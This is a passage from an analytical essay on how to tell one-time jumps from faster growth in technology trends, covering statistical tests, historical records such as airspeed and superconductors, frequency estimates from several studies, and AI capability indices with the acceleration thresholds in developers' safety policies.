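Secrecy also limits the choice of metric. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them, so few could be used to measure progress against computing power. Estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers do not release the models. All 35 open systems had estimates, but none had a METR time horizon.

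Costa recommends testing a common set of systems, from weak to strong, on both the old and new versions whenever a test changes. Researchers could then convert the old scores before looking for jumps. If an apparent jump coincides with a revision and disappears when they use one version throughout, it came from the change in the test rather than from the technology.

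## Telling a jump from noise and from faster growth

A record far above the old trend may be a one-time jump, the start of faster progress, or a lucky result that later ones will not match. One equation for the value y of a metric at date t can represent all of these:

y = a + b × t + L × D + S × (t − T) × D + e

The first two terms are the old trend, with value a at date zero and slope b. T is the date of a possible change. D equals 0 before T and 1 afterwards, so the terms containing it have no effect before T. L is a one-time, lasting rise in level, and S is the change in slope, in units per year. The last term, e, is noise, meaning anything that moves single results off the line, such as measurement errors or a customer with unusual needs. For an exponential trend, y is the logarithm of the metric.

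If only L is above zero, the metric jumps and then runs parallel to the old trend. If only S is above zero, the growth rate rises at T without a jump, and the gap between the metric and the old trend widens every year.

### Why a few results are not enough

The first result after date T cannot show whether a metric has jumped or started growing faster. Suppose the metric stands at 600 units at T and has been growing by 2 units a year. One year later, a new record reaches 642 units, 40 more than the trend predicted. AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of 20 years of progress at the earlier rate. A one-time rise of 40 units would explain the record, but so would extra growth of 40 units a year. Five years after T, the metric would reach 650 units in the first case and 810 in the second.

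The extra 40 units could also be noise. If so, later results would return to the old trend, but the record would stay at 642 until the trend reached that level in year 21. On a graph of records, a fluke therefore looks like a jump followed by a flat stretch.

Further results separate L from S, but slowly. If the noise has a typical size of σ, the typical error in S after n yearly results is:

error in S = σ × √(12 / (n × (n² − 1)))

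The table uses noise of 10 units and assumes that the researcher knows both T and the old trend exactly.

| Yearly results after T | Typical error in L (units) | Typical error in S (units per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 1 |

Researchers commonly accept an effect only if it is at least twice its standard error. By that standard, a 40-unit rise in level becomes clear after three results, while a doubling of the old growth rate, from 2 to 4 units a year, takes eleven results to confirm. With fewer than eleven, a researcher who overestimates the rise in level will tend to underestimate the change in slope, and the combined curve will still fit the data.

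### Searching for the date of the change

Researchers seldom know T in advance. They usually look for the date at which the series seems to change most, and even a series that never changed will have such a date by chance. If someone tests ten unrelated series and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The chance is lower for ten candidate dates in the same series, because the tests share most of their data, but it is still well above 5%.

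In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews published the standard test for a change at an unknown date. A researcher calculates the test statistic for every candidate date, takes the largest, and compares it with the maximum expected by chance if nothing had changed. At the 5% level, the threshold for a change in one coefficient rises from 3.84 when the date is known to about 8.7 when the researcher searches the middle 70% of the series. Andrews' thresholds are for series without a trend, so a researcher testing a record series would need to simulate suitable thresholds.

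The search skips both ends of the series because a date near an end leaves too few results on one side. This makes the test much less useful for forecasters, who mostly want to know about the latest record.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this approach in 1998 to series with several changes. Their procedure adds another change only if it improves the fit by more than chance would. Such a test could help decide whether to fit one straight line or several to a series such as the land speed records, a choice AI Impacts makes by judgement.

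### Progress as a random walk

In the equation above, noise is temporary, so a lucky result has no effect on the next one. But engineers build on the best existing design, so a lucky advance may improve every later result. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, allow for this by treating progress as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by an average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The next year's change starts from the new level, so every shock shifts the level permanently, and a jump is an unusually large shock.

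This model can turn the distance from a trend into a probability. In its simplest form, the shocks are independent and have variance K² (the square of their typical size). Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The τ future shocks contribute τ × K² to the variance of the forecast error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, and that mistake grows with every year of the forecast, adding τ² × K² / m:

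variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ² / m)

The forecaster then divides the actual error by the square root of this variance and uses Student's t distribution to find how often chance would produce an error that large. This distribution is a bell curve with thick tails, which allow for K being an estimate too.

For example, suppose the logarithm of a metric has risen by an average of 0.10 a year for five years, with a typical yearly shock of 0.10. If the next year's result is 50% above the forecast, it is about four years ahead of the trend, and the chance of a result at least that high is about 1%. A forecaster who wrongly treated the estimated drift and shock size as exact would put the chance at roughly 1 in 40,000. A jump of the same size in years is much less surprising when the forecast was made earlier. If the result is 50% above a forecast made five years earlier, it is still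 about four years ahead of the trend, but the chance of a result at least that high is about 13%.

Farmer and Lafond applied the model to 53 technologies, using only data available before each forecast. After rescaling, the errors for different technologies and forecast lengths followed nearly the same distribution. Their full model also allows successive shocks to be correlated. If the correlation is positive, a very good year makes another good year more likely, so fast progress after a jump doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying rate has changed.

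A random walk can also cause a false positive in a test for breaks. It need not return to a fixed line, so it can drift away for years without any change in its average rate. A test designed for temporary noise may report this drift as a break.

An advance that is surprising for its date is usually surprising for the amount produced as well, so a burst of production is unlikely to explain an apparent jump. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Wright's law did only slightly better, and in the vast majority of cases the two methods' errors were in the same direction and similar in size.

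The probabilities depend on the assumed distribution of shocks. Under such a model, the chance of a jump as large as the one from the first nuclear weapons would be so close to zero that it would be more reasonable to reject the model than to attribute the jump to chance. The method also needs regular measurements, but many of AI Impacts' series have only a few records at irregular intervals.

### Do jumps and faster growth go together?

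Grace noticed a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends. In 14 of the 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Only 20 of the 38 trends had any jump, so if jumps and rate changes were unrelated, one would expect about eight of the 15 to contain a jump, and fewer to have one that coincided with a rate change.

She suggests that a jump is therefore a sign of more fast progress to come, but calls this a quick observation that she had not carefully measured. At least 14 of the 88 jumps in the 20 trends coincided with a sharp change of pace. Her count does not show how many of the other 74 did too, so a forecaster who has just seen a jump cannot use it to tell how strong the sign is.

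In superconductors, a jump and faster growth came together. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1986 and by 5.7 kelvin a year from then on. In 1987 it jumped from 35 to 93 kelvin, equal to about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. A discovery the year before had opened up a new family of materials to search, which plausibly explains both the jump and the faster progress.

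The rate of 5.7 kelvin a year includes the jump, because AI Impacts starts the new trend in 1986, at 35 kelvin. Its series ends in 2015 with hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at about 203 kelvin. Starting the trend at 93 kelvin in 1987 instead gives about 3.9 kelvin a year, still more than nine times the old rate.

Hydrogen sulphide needs extreme pressure to superconduct at that temperature. At ordinary pressure, the faster progress was brief. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that a record of minus 220 degrees Fahrenheit, or 133 kelvin, stood for more than 30 years. Researchers had passed 130 kelvin by 1993. From 1987 until the 133-kelvin record was broken, the highest temperature rose by at most about 1.1 kelvin a year on average. Whether the growth-rate change lasted therefore depends on whether the metric includes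 materials under pressure.

Airspeed records show a similar pattern. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that they rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1955 and by 129 a year from then until 1965. In March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set a record of 1,132 miles per hour, beating the previous one by 310. That jump equalled 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it is included in the later rate. Measured from the Fairey Delta 2's record instead, the later rate is roughly 103 miles per hour a year, still more than six times the earlier one.

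This faster growth did not last either. The record rose from about 2,070 miles per hour in 1965 to 2,193 in 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane set it, an increase of only about 11 miles per hour a year. An average from 1956 to 1976 would show a much smaller change in the growth rate than one that stops in 1965.

### How much of the link comes from the method

Including the jump in the later rate exaggerates the change of pace, though in these two cases a large change remains without it. The method can also make faster growth look like a jump. Suppose progress becomes r times as fast, without any rise in level, and the next record comes h years later. AI Impacts' formula then gives:

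apparent jump = (r − 1) × h years

The Fairey Delta 2 broke an airspeed record that was about seven months old, and the pace of progress became about 6.4 times as fast. Faster growth alone would have produced an apparent jump of about three years, so most of the 19-year jump requires a real rise in level. For superconductors, faster growth would account for about nine years of the 140-year jump.

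The effect is much larger when measurements are far apart. AI Impacts counted the books produced in Western Europe at intervals of 50 or 100 years. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of production fell from 104 years to 43, so production grew about 2.4 times as fast. If that change came just after one count, the next count would show a jump of about 70 years if it came 50 years later, or about 140 years if it came 100 years later. A large discontinuity could therefore appear without any sudden rise in production. Grace considers faster growth the clearer effect of the printing press, since the jump around that time was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.

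Grace's way of counting may also make the link look stronger than it is. Someone who sees a jump in a graph is more likely to notice a change of slope at the same date than a gradual bend elsewhere. Grace herself asks whether the changes of pace were abrupt. Longer series are also more likely to show both jumps and changes of pace.

A fairer count would measure the later rate from the first record after each jump, over the same number of years in every trend, and compare it with the rate after ordinary records. The examples suggest that some of the link would remain, but the present count doesn't show how much.

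### Park and Magee's objection

In *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, Park and Magee (2016) conclude that no known results demonstrate "statistically reliable discontinuities in performance". They cite studies in which the performance of every technology examined improved exponentially over the long term. They argue that apparent jumps are not surprising in fast-moving fields, because many intermediate data points may be missing.

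One definition counts a product as discontinuous if it has the potential to improve performance five to ten times, or to cut costs by 30% to 50%. In a field that improves by 50% a year, ordinary progress produces a fivefold improvement in four years and a tenfold one in less than six. If nobody recorded the products in between, this steady progress would look like a jump.

AI Impacts' calculation is less prone to this mistake because it subtracts the years since the previous record, so steady growth during a gap in the data doesn't count as a jump. Missing data can still produce a false jump if progress sped up during the gap or if the estimate of the earlier growth rate is wrong.

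Long-term exponential growth does not rule out jumps. A random walk with drift grows exponentially on average, even though its steps are unequal. A few large jumps can go unnoticed when a curve fits a century of data well.

Park and Magee wrote before AI Impacts published its main results in 2020, but their complaint about statistical reliability still applies, because AI Impacts does not calculate how often a jump would appear by chance. The omission hardly matters for a jump as extreme as the one from nuclear weapons, but a formal test would be useful for the dozens of smaller jumps in irregular series.

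### Looking for breaks in patents instead

Park and Magee propose to look for discontinuities in knowledge rather than in performance. They treat the patents in a field as a network, linked by citations to earlier patents, and try to identify the important patents where a discontinuity occurred.

They compare five ways of scoring patents. The simplest counts how often later patents in the field cite a given patent. Another measures the patent's persistence, or how much of its knowledge survives in later patents, including those that cite it only indirectly. A third multiplies these two numbers. A fourth identifies weak links between the most persistent patents, where a new line of knowledge may have replaced an old one.

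The most successful score looks for patents that combine separate lines of work:

score = persistence × paths / (1 + citations + paths)

Here, "paths" is the number of main paths that meet at the patent, and "citations" is the number of earlier patents in the field that it cites. A main path is a chain of citations that connects highly persistent patents. A patent where two paths meet scores a third of its persistence if it cites three earlier patents, but only about 9% of its persistence if it cites 20. This keeps patents with long citation lists from scoring highly just because they touch many paths.

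To test the scores, Park and Magee simulated 30 years of patents in fields of 600 to 30,000 patents. They planted one artificial discontinuity in each network and checked whether each score could be used to find it. The combined score ranked it among the top three patents with a probability of 96% to 99%, which was 12% to 34% better than the next-best score, depending on field size.

Park and Magee then applied the scores to patents for magnetic data storage. Earlier studies had identified three patents as representative of a breakthrough, a sensor that reads hard disks using an effect called giant magnetoresistance. They report that the results fully supported the simulation results.

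The simulation favoured the winning score because the planted patent combined two lines of knowledge and had a lasting influence on later patents, and the score rewards both features. The simulated networks also differed from the real one. Among the leading patents, persistence and citation counts had a weak positive correlation in the simulations but a weak negative one in the magnetic storage data. The test on real data covered a single field and three patents that the researchers had chosen in advance.

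Every field has a top three, so a high rank does not show that a discontinuity occurred. Persistence can also only be measured years later, because it depends on later patents. The method may help historians find important inventions, but it does not measure how far performance rose, so it cannot show whether the jumps in AI Impacts' series are real.

### Detecting faster progress in AI

AI researchers face a similar problem with more frequent data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical method behind the ECI. The method estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

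To find out how soon this method could detect faster progress, the researchers simulated models that improved steadily until 2027 and twice as fast from then on. They generated benchmark scores for these models and estimated the models' abilities from the scores alone. They then fitted the best models' results with a line that changes slope once, at whatever date fits best. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a chosen threshold.

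With moderate noise, the method detected the doubled pace within two to three months if all models had sped up. This is much faster than the eleven years in the earlier example because the data are more frequent and less noisy. In the researchers' example, the noise in a model's ability is about 0.05 units, or roughly a month of ordinary progress. Raising the noise from half to four times its baseline made detection take about four times as long on average.

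But the method often flagged an acceleration when none had occurred. Its false-positive rate averaged 38%, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If progress doubled in one of every five periods tested and the method detected every case, about 60% of its detections would still be false. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible accelerations for further study, and suggest that more principled tests could reduce the errors.

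They also found that a fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one. This may be because the method raised so many false alarms that it would often have raised one around that time anyway.

The simulation did not test whether the method could distinguish faster growth from a jump. The artificial models changed slope but never jumped in level, so L was always zero. The false-positive rate therefore does not measure how often a one-time jump would set off the alarm.

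### What happened in 2024

Applied to real data from 2023 onwards, the method found a break in April 2024. The rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was 1.95 times the earlier pace, just below the researchers' threshold of two. Including older and sparser data gave a speed-up of about 1.7 times in mid-2024.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, using the ECI and data up to December 2025, found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024. This is not independent confirmation, because the index uses the same method and much of the same data. METR's time horizons are a more independent source, and they also suggest faster growth. METR identified a possible change in 2024 from doubling every seven months to doubling every four, about 1.75 times as fast.

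Part of this speedup could still be a jump, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best score rose from 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 2.16 for o1-mini in September, and then to 2.65 for GPT-5 in August 2025. If we treat the step to o1-mini as a jump and count only the progress after it, the pace is about 0.54 units a year, which is about 1.5 times the pace before April 2024 rather than 1.95 times.

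Later results make it unlikely that 2024 was only a jump. Since September 2024, the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year, roughly 1.75 times its pace before April 2024. This period begins with the first reasoning models, so the faster pace mostly excludes their initial advance. This evidence took two years of frequent releases to accumulate, and a few months would not have been enough. How long the faster growth will last is a separate question, as the airspeed records show.

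### How AI developers define a break in pace

Some AI developers have safety policies that require stronger precautions if AI begins to speed up AI research. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare how three of these policies define the change of pace:

- Anthropic's policy of April 2026 sets the threshold at twice the rate of progress expected without significant contributions from AI, if automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase.
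- OpenAI's policy of April 2025 describes AI that makes a generation's worth of improvement possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".
- Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number.

All three describe faster growth rather than a single jump. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They would compare a company's newest leading model with an earlier one released at least three months before:

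rate = (new score − earlier score) / years between the models

A company would cross the threshold if this rate were at least five times its baseline rate.

They chose these numbers to make the Anthropic and OpenAI definitions roughly equivalent. Anthropic explains a doubled rate as two years of ordinary progress in one year, which puts AI one year ahead of its old trend. Five times the ordinary rate for three months produces 15 months of progress in three, which also puts AI one year ahead.

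The proposed calculation uses only two scores, so it cannot distinguish a jump from faster growth. If progress continued at its ordinary rate for three months but one new model added a jump equal to a year of ordinary progress, the company would cross the threshold just as if research had become five times as fast. If the models were six months apart, the jump would have to equal two years of progress. How often a company releases models therefore affects whether a jump crosses the threshold.

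Anterola and colleagues want a fixed baseline because an updated one could hide a steady acceleration. Suppose the rate of progress rises by 50% every year. After five years it is more than seven times the original rate, but each year's rate is only 1.5 times the previous year's. A company that kept updating its baseline might never report a break.

They apply their rule to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, a gain of about 44 points a year. The baseline, from Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, is about 16 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below five. Measured the way historical jumps are, Mythos Preview came about 0.6 years ahead of that baseline.

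The result depends on the baseline period, and the one used here falls almost entirely after the break that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024. Before that break, the best models improved half as fast on the Rosetta Stone scale. If Anthropic's models did too, a baseline from that earlier period would raise the ratio to about 5.3, and Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold. Anterola and colleagues would accept a baseline from either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone, so their rule can't give a clear answer until researchers agree on a single period.

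Even a clear answer would not show that AI caused the faster progress, since a company might have used more computing power. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have risen unusually fast and whether research resources have changed. They also argue that faster progress may justify extra precautions whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for other risks.

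## How often jumps occur in samples of technologies

Nobody has a complete list of technologies to sample from, so every estimate of how often jumps occur depends on how researchers picked their cases. AI Impacts picked 38 trends, mostly because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong's *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) uses 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors. The three projects also count different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

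### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more, spread over 20 of its 38 trends. Of the 88 jumps, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Of the 20 trends with jumps, 14 had at least two. Twelve trends had at least one jump that was both large and robust, and only two of those had a second.

One event can cause jumps in several metrics, so Grace also counts the events. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, and the 14 large robust jumps came from the ten events in the table.

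| Event | Year | Metric | Size (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures (three series) | About 9,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size (two series) | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
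| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic (passengers and military payloads) | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7 ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

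The ten events cover a narrow range of technology. Four of them are faster ways of getting something across the Atlantic, and the pyramid accounts for three of the 12 trends with a large robust jump. The share of technologies that jumped therefore depends on what counts as one technology. AI Impacts grouped its 38 trends into 21 case studies, and the ten events produced large robust jumps in 12 of the trends (32%) and nine of the case studies (43%).

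Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Early in the project, many suggested examples turned out not to be jumps, which she took as a sign that few existed. Later suggestions were better, and her group also found many jumps where it was not particularly looking for them. Some of the increase came from calculating a size for every data point, which reveals jumps that look unremarkable on a graph. She is less sure how much those jumps matter.

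### Why the frequencies differ

AI Impacts expresses the frequency of large robust jumps in four main ways. The table's third column gives the same figure for only the trends that had such a jump.

| Measure | All trends | Trends with a jump | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trends | 32% | – | Did this trend jump at any time in the period studied? |
| Jumps per year | 0.1% | 0.2% | Will this trend jump in a given year? |
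| Share of new data points | 1.4% | 4.9% | Is the next entry in the series a jump? |
| Share of total progress | 14% | 38% | Did a given level of performance arrive in a jump? |

In the bridge records from 1826 to 1931, a single jump produces three very different figures. The George Washington Bridge was the only large robust jump in those 105 years, a rate of about 1% a year. But builders broke the record only ten times, so the bridge accounts for 10% of the new records. It also supplied 503 of the 891 metres gained, or 56% of the progress. The annual rate is the lowest figure because most years had no new record, and the share of progress is the highest because a large jump adds more metres than an ordinary record.

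The annual rate also depends heavily on where the series starts. If the series runs from the Roman arch of 27 BC to 1998, the George Washington Bridge is one jump in about 2,000 years, or 0.05% a year, which is about a twentieth of the earlier rate.

AI Impacts calculated an annual rate for each trend and then averaged the rates, which limits the influence of very long series. For example, if one trend had a single jump in 100 years and another had one in 1,000, their rates would be 1% and 0.1%, and the average would be 0.55%. Pooling the years instead would give two jumps in 1,100 years, or 0.18%. AI Impacts also reports a pooled rate of about 0.02% a year for its own data, but warns that this figure depends strongly on how often a series begins with thousands of years of poor data.

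A rate of 0.1% a year is compatible with 32% of trends having a jump, because the 32% covers the whole period studied. A trend with a steady 0.1% chance of a jump each year would need about 385 years to have a 32% chance of at least one. Several of AI Impacts' series are far longer than that, and others cover only a few decades.

### Why selection makes 32% an upper bound

People suggest a technology for a study of jumps because they have heard that it jumped, so the study can greatly overstate how often jumps occur. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 trends contain a large robust jump. If people suggest half of those 50 and only 5% of the other 950, the study will examine about 73 trends, of which 25 contain a jump. The study will report a frequency of 34%, when the true frequency is 5%.

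The 32% can't be corrected for selection because nobody knows how well AI Impacts' contributors could spot a jump in advance. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Selection also inflates the other three frequencies, since they come from the same trends.

The 32% figure is not a strict upper bound, because AI Impacts may have missed jumps in the trends it examined. It studied some of them for only part of their history. For seven trends, data were usually so scarce that the researchers mainly checked whether one particular advance could have been a jump, and they found no jumps. A real jump in a short or noisy series would also fail the robustness test.

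Grace lists the result of a more random sample among the questions that her project leaves open.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to find out how often jumps occur by looking at 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology. He expected the selection to be mostly random, but acknowledges that Wikipedia's editors may have favoured well-known examples or ones from English-speaking countries.

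He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever jumped, rather than collecting a record series for it. This let him include technologies without usable data, such as calendars and cryptography, but it also made the results depend on his judgment. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many, and suggested that several people could rate the same list to reduce this bias.

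By his count, 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities "big", or 24% of the list. Even if his judgments were perfect and the list were random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of technologies with a big discontinuity would be roughly 14% to 37%.

Sempere (2020) published the ratings and reasons in a spreadsheet, *Added techprior database*. The 12 technologies with a "big" rating are aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. The transistor is on the list even though Sempere marked it only as a possible discontinuity.

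Sempere's idea of a discontinuity is broader than AI Impacts'. He counts the whole of radar's extremely fast development during the Second World War, while accepting that engineers built a series of gradually better radars. AI Impacts' method would measure each radar separately and might find only a change in the growth rate. Sempere also counts the automobile for the speed at which Ford produced cars, and petroleum because its use took off around 1850, though neither is a jump in a product's performance.

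Sempere's spreadsheet places three of the 12 at the start of the technology: nuclear technology, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction. AI Impacts treats such beginnings separately, although it could still measure nuclear weapons as a jump by placing them in the longer history of explosives. Without these three, Sempere's share would fall from 24% to 18%.

### From 12 technologies to 0.1% a year

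Sempere then estimated how many of his 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. He assumed that a third would prove large and robust on closer study, which gives four technologies in 50, or 8%, and rounded this to about 10%. He also thinks that requiring robustness excludes real discontinuities that lack good data. His example is the fall in book prices after the European printing press, which AI Impacts does not count as large and robust.

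To get an annual rate, he measured how long each technology had existed before its first big discontinuity. The average was 1,055 years, which implies a rate of about 0.1% a year. He thought this average was too long because aviation, aluminium and printing all go back many centuries. The earliest big discontinuity in his data is printing in 1450, and the next is petroleum in 1850, so jumps seem to have been rare before the Industrial Revolution.

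He therefore left out printing and measured each waiting time from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later. The remaining 11 waiting times range from 13 to 163 years and average 88, which gives a chance of about 1% a year that a jump occurs. This rate applies only to technologies that jump at some point. Multiplying it by the 10% chance that a technology ever jumps gives 0.1% a year for a technology about which nothing else is known.

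The 1% estimate is probably too high, because the average waiting time behind it includes only technologies that have already jumped. A technology that will have its first big discontinuity in 2100 is missing from the data, and its long wait would have raised the average. Sempere warns that the chance may not be the same every year. For example, there could be a minimum wait after an invention, or one period of rapid change within the inventor's lifetime and another generations later.

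Sempere's rate of 0.1% a year matches AI Impacts' figure, but the match is weak support for either, because two errors in opposite directions may have brought AI Impacts' rate close to his. Selection made AI Impacts' rate too high. But the rate also covers thousands of years of ancient history, whereas Sempere counts only from 1750. Nine of AI Impacts' ten events happened after that date, so starting its series in 1750 would probably raise its rate.

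### The reply about broad categories

Someone who had worked on AI Impacts' investigation replied that Sempere's estimate was reasonable but perhaps too high. According to the reply, people suggested technologies, the researchers dropped some after a brief look, and they collected data only on the rest. The 32% is the share of those remaining technologies that turned out to have a large robust jump.

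On this account, Sempere's reading of Wikipedia corresponds to the suggestions and the brief look. Multiplying his 24% by AI Impacts' 32% gives about 8%, which matches his own estimate.

The reply then checks the 32% against the eight items on Sempere's list that AI Impacts had also investigated. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausible big discontinuities and the eighth as a possible medium one. AI Impacts found three discontinuities, all large and robust, and all among the seven. That is about 43% of the seven, which suggests that 32% is too low.

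But the reply also argues that many of Sempere's entries are whole fields. Robotics, for instance, contains many separate technologies, while condoms are a single product. Most broad fields might contain at least one jump even if jumps are very rare, so the rate for a single technology should be much lower than the rate for a field. According to the reply, AI could plausibly be treated as a broad field, in which case the higher rate would apply, but many jumps within such a field might not matter for safety, such as a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer.

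Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to show that 32% was wrong. If the true rate were 32%, the chance of finding exactly three discontinuities in eight would be 27%, almost the same as the 28% chance of finding exactly two.

He then tested the argument about broad fields by splitting his list by whether an entry had more than one broad subcategory. Big discontinuities were equally common in both groups, at 24%. Medium ones were more common in the broad fields, at 29% versus 10%. He called this somewhat consistent with the reply's argument, and noted that broad fields differ in other ways too. They may attract more talent and money, but a given percentage improvement may be harder to achieve in a whole field than in one product.

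This comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The percentages come from five big discontinuities among 21 broad fields and seven among 29 narrower ones. With groups this small, chance could hide a difference of 20 percentage points. Sempere also classified the fields himself, partly by intuition.

### Short bursts in electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong measured progress directly, using 1,739,040 records from the catalogues of the distributors DigiKey and Mouser. They defined a capability as one numerical property of one type of component, such as the clock frequency of memory chips. For each year they found the level that only the best 1% of products exceeded, and they took the highest such level so far as the frontier.

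A year counts as an advance if the frontier improves by more than 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or more than about 26% (10^0.10 ≈ 1.26). If lower values are better, as with leakage current, the value must fall by more than about a fifth. Advances in consecutive years form one episode.

In 29 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong selected by hand, 49 of the 63 episodes (77.8%) lasted a single year. The share stayed between 72% and 83% for thresholds between about 1.12-fold and twofold. At about 2.5-fold, all 18 remaining episodes lasted one year.

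They also compared the gain in each advance year with the total gain over that year and the next two. On average, across 73 three-year periods, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the improvement. Under steady exponential growth, it would have accounted for one third.

Part of this difference comes from how the periods were chosen. Every period begins with an advance, so the first year was selected for its large gain, while gains in the other two years can be any size. Gaps in the data can exaggerate the first gain further, because if a year has too few products to measure, the next measured gain may include several years of progress.

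### Comparing the bursts with chance

Single-year episodes would be common even if advances came at random. Suppose the probability of an advance is p every year, whatever happened the year before. Once an episode has started, it ends after one year unless the following year also brings an advance. The probability of that outcome is:

share of episodes lasting one year = 1 − p

M'Hamdi and Jeong found that 77.8% of episodes in 29 selected capabilities lasted a single year, which is the share chance would produce if advances came in about 22% of years. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, they counted 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. At that rate, chance would make 89% of episodes last a single year, more than the 77.8% they found.

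The 29 capabilities may have advanced more often than the wider set. They had at least 77 advance years, counting one for each of the 49 one-year episodes and at least two for each of the 14 longer ones. M'Hamdi and Jeong also count 494 observations in which the frontiers of these capabilities did not advance. Together, the two counts suggest that the frontiers advanced in around 13% of observations. If advances occurred at random at that rate, about 55 of the 63 episodes would last one year, compared with the actual 49.

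Advances were therefore no more isolated than they would be if their timing were random, and they may have clustered slightly. Any clustering could arise simply because some components improve faster than others and so contribute more advances in consecutive years.

Random timing can also produce the 79.3% figure. Suppose that all advances are the same size, that they occur independently in 22.2% of years, and that the frontier does not move in other years. The two years after an advance then contain no further advance 60.5% of the time, one 34.6% of the time, and two 4.9% of the time. In these cases, the first advance makes up all, half, or a third of the total gain over the three years, respectively, which averages to 79.4%. If advances occurred in 11% of years, the average would be 89%, though small gains in the other years would lower it.

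M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that establishing a pattern of long stability broken by sudden change would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events. They ran a related test on the 204 capabilities, shuffling the dates of the advances within each one. The real advances were spaced differently from those in the fully random shuffles. When the shuffles kept each advance within its eight-year block, to allow for slow changes in the rate, the difference was no longer significant by their standard.

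### An attempt to forecast the advances

M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict which of the 204 capabilities would advance each year. Their simpler model used four facts about the frontier's history, including its recent growth and the time since its last advance. A larger model added 20 facts about the market, such as how many manufacturers had products near the frontier and whether a rival was catching up with the leader. They tested both models on each year from 2005 to 2023, fitting them only to data from before the year being tested.

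The extra information made the forecasts worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong measured how often a model ranked a capability that advanced above one that did not. Random guesses would average 0.5 on this measure. The larger model scored 0.042 lower on average than the smaller one and did worse in 15 of the 19 years. It was also overconfident, since advances followed only 10% of the time when it gave probabilities between 30% and 40%.

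The simpler model was not much use for setting probabilities either. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, was 0.0980, where lower is better. Advances came in 262 of the 2,393 cases tested. Giving every capability the same 10.9% chance every year would have scored 0.0975, slightly better than the model. That forecast would have required knowing the average rate in advance, but nothing about any particular component.

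The advances may still be predictable from other information. The catalogues contain no sales figures, transaction prices or information about what buyers needed. M'Hamdi and Jeong suggest collecting such data from dated documents, but have not shown that it would improve the forecasts. An engineer who knew what a manufacturer was developing might also forecast the advances better.

### Why a step is not yet a jump in years

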